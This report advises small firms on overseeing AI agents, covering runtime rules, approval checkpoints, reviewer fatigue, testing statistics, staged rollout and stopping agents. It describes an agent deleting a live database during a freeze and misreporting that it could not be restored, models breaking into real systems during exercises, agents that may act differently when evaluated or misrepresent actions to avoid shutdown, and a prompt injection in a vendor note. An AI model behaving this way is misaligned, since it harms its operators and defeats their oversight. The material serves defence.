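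Another feature lets a rule apply to a whole class of information. If the wholesaler prohibits the agent from forwarding "confidential supplier documents" and later adds rebate agreements to that class, the unchanged rule covers them too. Someone still has to put each new kind of document in the right class.

Authority creep, as Joshi and colleagues call it, is the most useful point here for a small firm. A firm starts with a cautious trial, then gradually raises limits and removes confirmations until the agent has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the limit is part of the policy, raising it becomes a recorded change that somebody has to authorise. If the manager at the wholesaler were busy, Ortiz could not quietly raise the limit for unapproved orders from $500 to $2,000.

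These rules do not replace rules about paths, because the system of Joshi and colleagues examines one action at a time, as a combination of agent, action and resource. To apply the rule about confidential prices, the wholesaler would also have to supply the fact that the agent had opened Alder's list. A separate program could track the path, and the system could use the result to decide what the agent may and must do.

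### What runtime rules cost and miss

The checks seem to be fast. In preliminary measurements on one computer, Joshi and colleagues' prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, which is short compared with the time a language model needs to respond. But the prototype only simulates credential checks, and the team is still connecting it to the systems that run real agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments. Its three authors work for Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Neither paper shows how much harm such rules prevent in practice or how much useful work they block.

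A firm can estimate how many false blocks a rule will cause before turning it on. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running each new rule in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The wholesaler could do this for two weeks while the manager still approves every order. Adding rules one at a time is also sensible, because many low scores can together trigger a block that no single rule would have caused. With ten independent rules that each give 0.1, the combined score is about 0.65.

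Those scores are the least reliable part of the method. A score of 0.7 should mean that seven out of ten such actions would break the rule. Checking this requires many past actions that people have judged, and Kaptein and colleagues say nobody has enough yet. Kyvvu's own engine treats the scores as a measure of seriousness instead. The wholesaler can mostly avoid the issue by using yes-or-no rules, which cover most of what firms need.

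The engine can also fail, and the firm must then either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues think stopping them is the only acceptable default where regulation requires these checks. Stopping them also suits the wholesaler, since the manager can place orders by hand for a day. When several agents work at once, the shared facts may be slightly out of date. One agent could open Alder's prices and another could email Birch before the engine has recorded the first action.

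Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for agents at the time of writing but fragile, especially for an agent that has a long-term memory, can see its own scores and has a goal that conflicts with the rules. The agencies already warn that agents may bypass instructions to reach their objectives. The wholesaler should therefore prevent the agent from accessing the scores and look for patterns such as a run of orders just below a limit. A person should review these patterns over weeks, because an agent's behaviour can also drift slowly while each step stays within the rules.

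These controls work only if the agent's actions pass through the checking point. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact a supplier's system directly, and the request would never reach the engine. The purchasing agent does not need to run code, so the wholesaler should not give it that ability. An agent that does need it should run in a sandbox whose only route to the network is through the checking point.

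Bought products raise a similar difficulty, because the software company may provide logs but no way to intercept an action. The wholesaler can still put checks in the systems it controls, such as its ordering system and mail server. But if the software company later adds a web browser to the product, the agent could send a message through a supplier's contact form, bypassing the mail server. The rule about confidential prices would not apply to that message until somebody extended it to web traffic.

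## When should a person approve an agent's action, and does approval work?

When a runtime rule cannot determine whether an action is acceptable, the software can refer it to a person. An approval checkpoint is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's decision. At the wholesaler, PUR-01 prepares each order, and the purchasing manager approves or rejects it before the supplier sees it.

A person has to check an agent's action before the agent takes it. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents typically run a task from start to finish, and users inspect only the result. Checking afterwards works for a draft report, but PUR-01's result is an order that a supplier may already have accepted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone.

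### Which actions should wait for a person

IMDA lists four triggers for a checkpoint.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, or anything that may create legal liability | Any order, since it may bind the firm |
| Irreversible action | Permanently deleting data, sending a message, making a payment | An email that accepts a supplier's new terms |
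| Unusual behaviour | Choosing a delivery route twice the typical length | An order three times the usual size |
| A limit set by the user | Purchases above an amount the user chose | Every order for fridges while the firm is in dispute with their maker |

Taken literally, the second trigger would make the manager approve every email. The wholesaler could let PUR-01 ask about delivery dates with a fixed template and require approval only for messages it writes without the template.

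Unclear instructions could be another trigger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who supervise coding agents, and 57% wanted the agent to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. PUR-01, for example, should ask which ovens the manager means if the firm stocks two sizes. But this trigger depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so it can only supplement triggers that separate software applies.

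IMDA considers a simple yes or no from the reviewer enough for straightforward actions, and says firms can require a written reason for high-risk decisions. It also suggests letting people edit a complex plan. For example, the manager should be able to change 360 ovens to 36 without rejecting the whole order.

### What the request should show

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs or raw data. But a request can be too short to show the risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the auditor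 is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
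| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do overall | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The statement of consequences may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The display depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of violations, and reviewers would get no useful warning about the rest.

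For the oven order, the request could read: "Order 360 ovens from Alder for $142,200. The agent used a stock figure of 40. The stock record shows 400. The largest oven order this year was 30." The ordering system should fetch the recorded stock figure itself, because PUR-01 would repeat its mistake. The system can then compare the two figures and refuse the order without asking anyone, which is better than relying on the manager to spot the difference.

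### Checkpoints at Tencent and X0PA

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses a coding agent called CodeBuddy that can write, test and release software. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the type of action.

| Action | Default | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Edit files | Approval | Until the session ends |
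| Run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval | Not specified |
| Use an outside tool through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or deny | Set by the rule, with an extra trust check when a new MCP server first connects |

Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project that handles secrets. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the user where the file will go and that the original data will not change. These explanations are useful, but if the agent writes them itself, a prompt injection could make it describe a harmful command as harmless. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the details from a separate record of the agent's actions.

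The permanent approval for shell commands looks permissive, since a shell command can do almost anything. Tencent partly compensates by watching for suspicious variations. For example, CodeBuddy can ask again if a developer permanently approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file. IMDA does not report how often this check works, or how often developers refuse a request.

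X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents help to assess, rank and interview job applicants. Recruiters and hiring managers must approve the shortlist and the final choice. They see each candidate's matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and can override it. X0PA trains them to expect mistakes from the agents, such as misreading an unconventional career, giving less reliable scores to candidates they have little data on, or missing nuances in an interview.

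Telling reviewers where the agent tends to fail is more useful than telling them to be careful, but the agent's scores may still sway them. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. A recruiter who approves a shortlist may also never look at a good candidate whom the agent ranked 200th. X0PA's customers could address both problems by having recruiters assess a random sample of applicants, including low-ranked ones, before seeing any scores.

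### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

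People who supervise agents make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

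*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to make a web-browsing agent's work easier to review. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In earlier sessions, some people accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

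People without a software background did somewhat better when they had to approve every action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on each action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. They approved 88% of unrequested calls to an airport but only 21% of public posts about the user's travels. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since users can welcome help they didn't ask for.

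The worst result comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test on 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many.

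The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, its automated alternative to manual approval, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode would block.

These studies' results may differ partly because bad requests were more common in some than in others. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so their volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to a manager's normal day. A firm should therefore be wary of a high catch rate from a short test full of bad requests.

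### How people use approval in practice

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But they reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands. People also reject plans for reasons of taste, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

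Users often turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved actions that ran without individual approval. Some users had turned the requests off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the requests contained too little information for the user. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

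In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of a security incident or risky practice involving agents were more likely than others to do this, perhaps because they used agents in different ways. Warning staff about incidents may therefore do little by itself.

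Experienced users seem to replace approval with supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well if a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but it would not help the wholesaler's manager after PUR-01 had sent an order.

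### A day with 400 requests

Review can quickly become a burden. Suppose the wholesaler makes PUR-01 get the manager's approval before every action, including opening a catalogue, and he receives 400 requests a day, of which four (1%) are bad. At 30 seconds per request, he spends 3.3 hours a day reviewing all 400.

If he catches 80% of the bad requests, an average of 0.8 a day get through. If he is tired and catches 30%, 2.8 get through. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 3.5 would get through, and he would spend almost half his working day stopping one bad request every two days.

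Now suppose he reviews only the riskiest tenth, 40 requests, which takes 20 minutes, and that the shorter list keeps his catch rate at 80%. The result depends on how many of the four bad requests are in that tenth:

| Share of bad requests in the riskiest tenth | Bad requests that get through each day |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.8 |
| Half | 2.4 |
| One in ten, as if the firm had chosen at random | 3.7 |

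Reviewing less therefore works only if the firm can tell in advance where the bad requests will be. A manager reviewing the shorter list lets fewer bad requests through than a tired manager reviewing everything, as long as the list contains more than about 38% of them. The count also treats all bad requests as equally serious. If the 360 unreviewed requests only read files or draft orders, the manager still sees any order that results. The risk tiers should therefore put the serious mistakes on his list, even if they can't catch every mistake.

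The manager could also spend the saved time on closer review. At two minutes each, 40 requests would take 80 minutes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding a fault itself takes time, which may explain part of the difference, and extra time doesn't guarantee success. But a manager cannot open the stock record and check it in 30 seconds.

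### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends that firms regularly audit human oversight. They can check how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate), how long reviewers take to decide, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose the manager rejects eight of 1,000 orders, all eight of them bad, for an override rate of 0.8%. If there were ten bad orders in total, he caught 80% of them and two got through. If there were 80, he caught 10% and 72 got through. A target for rejections would make things worse, because he could meet it by refusing harmless orders.

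The firm can plant errors to tell the two cases apart. Ruth Hale, the operations director, could add 20 false orders to the manager's queue over three months and set the ordering system to block them even if he approves them. If he catches 16, his catch rate is about 80%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be below 60% or above 90%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the manager should know that the firm runs these tests. Hale could also have someone recheck a random sample of approved orders, which would reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

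Response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the manager approves a $142,200 order in two seconds, he has not read it. If he takes ten minutes, he may have investigated the order or been interrupted. Comparing reviewers works only if they handle similar requests. The wholesaler has just one regular reviewer, so it would have to compare his decisions with his earlier ones. Asking him how confident he feels would help little, given how confident the programmers were in faulty code.

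A firm should also count good orders that the reviewer wrongly rejects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, covers the risks that people introduce by intervening as well as those from the AI. All these measures depend on records, and only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

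Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He compared the requirements in 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people could not do what the policies required. People followed bad advice, overrode good advice and often trusted a system more when its advice came with explanations. Green concludes that such policies give false reassurance, because a government can adopt a flawed system by promising that somebody will check it.

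The promise of human oversight also shifts blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose such a system bear more responsibility than the officer who used it.

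Green wrote about governments, mostly about systems that advise officials on matters such as bail and welfare. A wholesaler's manager has an easier task than a judge, because he can check an order against a stock record, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. But studies of agents have similar findings, and the wholesaler could easily make the same mistake of excusing an unreliable agent because the manager approves everything.

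Green would keep people involved, but he would require agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A private firm can adopt the first two steps. If planted errors show that the manager catches 40% of bad orders, the managing director should decide whether the firm can afford the other 60%. If it can't, the firm should improve the agent or take away its power to place orders.

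Having fewer checkpoints is a partial answer to Green, since it saves time and should reduce fatigue. In Yan's study, however, one group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked fewer unrequested actions than participants who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An 18-action session is probably too short to show the benefits of less fatigue, but the result shows that a firm gains little from fewer requests if people approve them carelessly. If an action should never be approved, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, the firm should block it outright.

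An automated check could take over much of the routine review. In Anthropic's test, its automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of dangerous commands. People refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let the other 11% through. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

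Better reviewers would help too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Darapaneni and colleagues want training to include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and want people to be able to override it without harming their careers. A manager whose bonus depends on fast ordering lacks that freedom, even if he has a reject button.

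Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The benefit of practice with errors may also wear off quickly. Participants caught half the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups were small, but Green also notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, so a single course at launch is unlikely to be enough.

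The firm must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends refusing by default if a supervisor is unreachable, or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Under that rule, PUR-01 would not place an order that needs the manager's approval while the manager was at lunch. Refusing can also cause problems, such as a missed delivery slot, so a deputy should receive urgent requests after, say, an hour. Unanswered requests should also expire. Otherwise the manager could return from a week's holiday to 60 waiting orders, based on old stock figures, and approve them all at once.

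## How should an agent be tested, released in stages and stopped?

Even a careful manager will approve some bad orders, so the wholesaler needs to know how often PUR-01 prepares them. The firm can learn part of this from tests before launch and will learn the rest from live use, so it should start the agent on a small amount of work and be able to stop it quickly.

### What to test

A firm can test a chatbot by comparing its answers with correct ones. An agent needs broader testing because it can reach the right result and still do something wrong on the way, such as opening a confidential file it doesn't need. IMDA therefore wants firms to test the whole workflow, and lists four things to check.

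| What to test | Test for the wholesaler | PUR-01 passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | Restock ovens from five suppliers' catalogues | The draft has the right product, quantity and price |
| Obedience to policy | The cheapest oven comes from an unapproved supplier | It picks an approved supplier and asks for approval |
| Tool calls | The stock record has changed since last week | It checks the stock before drafting, and uses the new figure |
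| Robustness | A supplier's site stops responding halfway through an order | It does not order twice |

Software can grade an agent's tool calls, because each has an exact right value. A person or a second language model has to grade emails and written reasoning, and a person should regrade some of what the model grades. A firm with several agents also has to test them together, for example to see what the others do after an attacker takes over one of them.

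None of this shows whether the controls work, because a well-behaved agent never tries to break them. The tester should make the forbidden requests directly, using PUR-01's credentials without involving the model. He could submit an order for $5,001 without a director's signature, try to pay an invoice, and reuse a cancelled token. The system should reject and log every request. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers agents that exceed their instructions, likewise recommends attacking the controls before relying on them.

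City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, had its internal agents tested for leaks between departments. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. For example, its testers logged in as someone with access only to property data and tried to find out a hotel's revenue over several questions. They compared the answers with those an authorised user received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. IMDA describes the method but not the results. The wholesaler could use the same method by asking PUR-01, over several friendly emails from "Birch", what other firms charge for ovens.

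### Testing agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents look at screenshots, then click and type as a person would. Google and three Singaporean agencies, including IMDA and GovTech, the government technology agency, tried them on three public-sector jobs: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the chatbot job, the agent coped well with different languages and formats but struggled to reproduce long replies accurately because it read them from screenshots. In the social assistance job, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to use everything it received. IMDA suggests giving the agent more specific instructions. If a firm knows beforehand which details a form requires, it would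 be safer to give the agent only those.

The testers also had a chatbot reply with harmful instructions, and in some cases the agent opened whatever web address the chatbot gave it. A list of permitted sites would block this. IMDA gives no failure rates, so the case is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how safe these agents are.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose PUR-01 passes 300 tests without a failure. It may still have a rare fault that never came up. If the true failure rate is p, the agent passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

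(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests, the upper bound on the rate of bad actions is 1%. If PUR-01 takes 400 actions a day, the tests cannot rule out an average of four bad ones a day. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that takes many more tests.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad actions the tests cannot rule out, at 400 actions a day |
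|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 40 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 4 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 every five days |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 a month |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, or six failures a day. To bring it back to 1% after fixing the fault, the firm needs 300 new tests of the fixed version with no failures. Repeating only the failed test isn't enough, because the fix may have broken something else.

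The tests and the forecast must also use the same unit. If each test is a complete order and an order takes 20 actions, 300 tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate per order, not per action. At 400 actions a day, PUR-01 handles 20 orders, so a 1% failure rate would mean one bad order every five days.

Independence is harder to achieve. If PUR-01's mistakes depend mostly on a catalogue's layout, running 30 catalogues through the agent ten times each gives the wholesaler closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the bound is nearer 10%. IMDA recommends both repetition and variety. Repeating a test shows whether the agent behaves consistently, and new catalogues show whether it can handle material it hasn't seen.

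### Why live use can be worse

The bound holds only if live work resembles the tests. A new supplier may send a photographed price list when every test used a typed one. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they try different versions of their text until one works, then reuse it. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 random attempts could therefore succeed every time after someone finds a version that works.

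ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. If it does, even 36,000 tests without a failure would mainly be evidence of how it behaves in tests. Some faults also take time to develop, such as a false stock figure that stays in memory for a month, or two agents that gradually get out of sync.

The grader also misses some failures. If it detects only half of all failures, 300 tests with no recorded failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%, not 1%.

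Controls can make live use safer than the bound suggests, because the bound counts what the agent attempts, and the ordering system may refuse some of those attempts. Controls are also easier to test than the model. Fixed software that rejects an order for $5,001 today will reject the same order tomorrow, so the wholesaler can learn more from a few tests around each limit than from hundreds of tests of the model. The limit tests need to be repeated only when somebody changes the software or its settings.

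### Releasing the agent in stages

A staged release limits the harm that remaining faults can do while the firm looks for them. IMDA suggests initially limiting who can use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech limited all three when it introduced coding agents.

GovTech's rollout began in October 2025 with two products, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical and held less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a way to reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox, and had people test these safeguards by attacking them.

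The second phase extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside contractors. GovTech is adding MCP connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma. After the first phase, it also gave users the option of a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without asking each time, and dropped a complicated local set-up that had put developers off.

GovTech held back the riskiest connections until it had built controls for them, an approach worth copying. IMDA mentions teething problems in the first phase, such as with network trust settings, but not what result would have made GovTech delay the second. A firm should decide what result would delay the next phase before the first one starts, because after an agent has been saving them work for three months, people will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

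The wholesaler's plan could look like this, with example figures:

| Stage | What PUR-01 does | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effects | Drafts orders from live catalogues, but nobody sends them | 300 varied drafts in a row have no serious error, and the controls refuse every forbidden request | Not applicable |
| Small group | Prepares orders for two suppliers; the manager approves each one | Three months pass without a breach of a limit, and the manager catches at least 80% of planted errors | An action gets past a control |
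| Wider use | Does the same for all approved suppliers | Six more months pass on the same terms | Two wrong orders reach suppliers in a month |
| Small orders alone | Places orders under $500, up to $2,000 a week in total | Not applicable | Nobody can explain an order |

During the trial, the manager keeps ordering as usual, so the firm can compare his orders with the agent's drafts. Somebody should look into each difference, because the mistake may be the manager's. The trial cannot show how PUR-01 handles suppliers' replies, because it sends them no emails, but a colleague can play the supplier to test this.

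A second stage with no failures is only limited evidence that the agent is reliable. At ten orders a week, 12 weeks produce 120 orders, and 120 clean orders are still consistent with a failure rate of 2.5%, which would mean 13 bad orders in a year of 520. The weekly cap of $2,000 therefore protects the wholesaler more than the clean record does, because it limits the loss even if the failure rate is high.

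PUR-01 should go back to the trial if its model changes, because the evidence so far concerns the old model. The manager may object to the weeks of extra work. If the software company allows it, the firm can shorten the trial by running the new model alongside the old one on saved catalogues.

### Watching a live agent

Somebody has to notice when a condition for moving back is met. IMDA describes three ways to raise an alert. Software can apply a fixed threshold, such as too many tool calls in a minute. Statistical methods can detect behaviour that is unusual for the agent. A second agent can monitor the first and flag inconsistencies.

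Thresholds are crude, but they catch some serious faults early. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to each other. Their tool calls multiply until the system runs short of capacity. Some agents then invent results, and others accept them as true. A limit on tool calls would stop this before the false results spread.

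Using agents to watch agents is more contentious. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests. These developers have too much data for people to read. NIST, NSA and CISA caution against relying on AI alone for this monitoring. The wholesaler has far less data, so Sam Ortiz, the IT manager, can read a random sample of PUR-01's logs every week as well as those flagged by software.

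The firm needs to choose its response to each alert in advance. An odd choice of supplier can wait for the weekly review, but if PUR-01 tries to open the payroll, software should halt it until someone has looked into it. IMDA also wants firms to use what they find to update their tests, so if PUR-01 mishandled a catalogue in March, that catalogue should be part of every test from April on.

### How to stop an agent

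An organisation has to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, so telling it to stop is not reliable.

At 400 actions in an eight-hour day, PUR-01 takes about 12 actions every 15 minutes. If it starts to send wrong orders, the wholesaler could proceed as follows:

1. Whoever notices the problem disables the PUR-01 account and phones Ortiz. Nobody on duty needs permission to do this.
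2. Ortiz sets the ordering system and mail server to refuse everything from PUR-01. This closes the gap in which a system might still accept a cancelled token.
3. He revokes the agent's certificate, its tokens and any keys that its tools use.
4. He halts its sub-agents and cancels their tokens separately. He also clears scheduled jobs and unsent emails, which could otherwise go out after the agent has stopped.
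5. He copies the logs, the agent's memory and its instructions, and notes the model version, before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
6. Ruth Hale, the operations director, lists every action since the first error. The manager reverses the most urgent ones first, such as an order that the supplier will ship that afternoon.
7. Hale tells the people affected what happened and what the firm is doing about it. They may include suppliers, anyone whose data leaked and the software company. The law may also require her to notify a regulator.

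Stopping and restarting need different rules. According to Johnson, the US agencies want executives to be told about the risks and then be more closely involved in decisions to pause or resume a project. That suits a restart, when there is time to think, but not an emergency stop at the wholesaler, where a needless halt means an hour of ordering by hand and a delay could cost $142,200 in ovens. Hale should restart PUR-01 only once somebody has found the cause and shown that the control now works.

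Stopping an agent can also do damage. If PUR-01 has cancelled an order but not yet placed the replacement, the warehouse may end up with neither, so step 6 has to cover unfinished tasks as well as wrong ones.

The plan also works only if the manager can still do the work himself. IMDA warns that people lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks, and may no longer know how to carry out a critical process when the agents fail. To stay in practice, the manager could place all the orders by hand for one week every quarter. The firm could hold a stop drill that week and time how long PUR-01 takes to stop.

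### Failures and the controls that were missing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

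The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had write access to live data. Replit's chief executive later announced the missing control, an automatic separation between development and live databases. Lemkin's experience also shows why whoever reverses an agent's actions should check the backups rather than ask the agent about them.

The technology company whose agent deleted production data in spring 2026 was still relying on instructions. A credential that cannot delete live data would have prevented the loss, as would a rule that a person must confirm each deletion in a separate system.

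The third failure happened in tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

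The test environment lacked a verified network barrier. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar escapes over the summer, and that security experts found that the test environments had too few technical barriers and too little outside monitoring. Many of the developers' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands more escapes.

PUR-01's trial without effects relies on the same kind of barrier, even though PUR-01 is not a hacking agent. If Ortiz leaves one real supplier's address in the settings, the agent will place real orders during the trial. Before he switches it on, he should try to reach a supplier from the test environment and confirm that he can't.

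### US guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

NIST, NSA and CISA issued the guidance in October 2026, after these escapes. It uses the US government's now preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI), where most firms would write "AI". Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. The agencies count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction, so actions that result from it are not SI control incidents.

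For the wholesaler, this separates problems that look alike. If PUR-01 orders from an unapproved supplier on its own initiative, that is probably a control incident. If a hidden instruction in a catalogue makes it do so, that is a cyber attack. If the ordering system blocks the order, the first case becomes a near-miss. Ordering 360 ovens because of a misread stock figure may be none of these, since the agent stayed within its limits. The wholesaler's incident plan needs to cover all four cases.

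Much of the advice on preparation suits a small firm. The agencies recommend limiting network access to a list of permitted addresses where possible, scoring incidents by severity, holding drills, and expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Other parts, such as stopping an agent from copying its own model, concern developers. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. But in its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

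Few firms seem ready to handle AI incidents. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises on such matters, gives his opinion that many organisations have well-rehearsed plans for cyber attacks but not many have updated them for AI incidents. Firms are also waiting for clearer rules about who does what. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters the agency still has to clarify.

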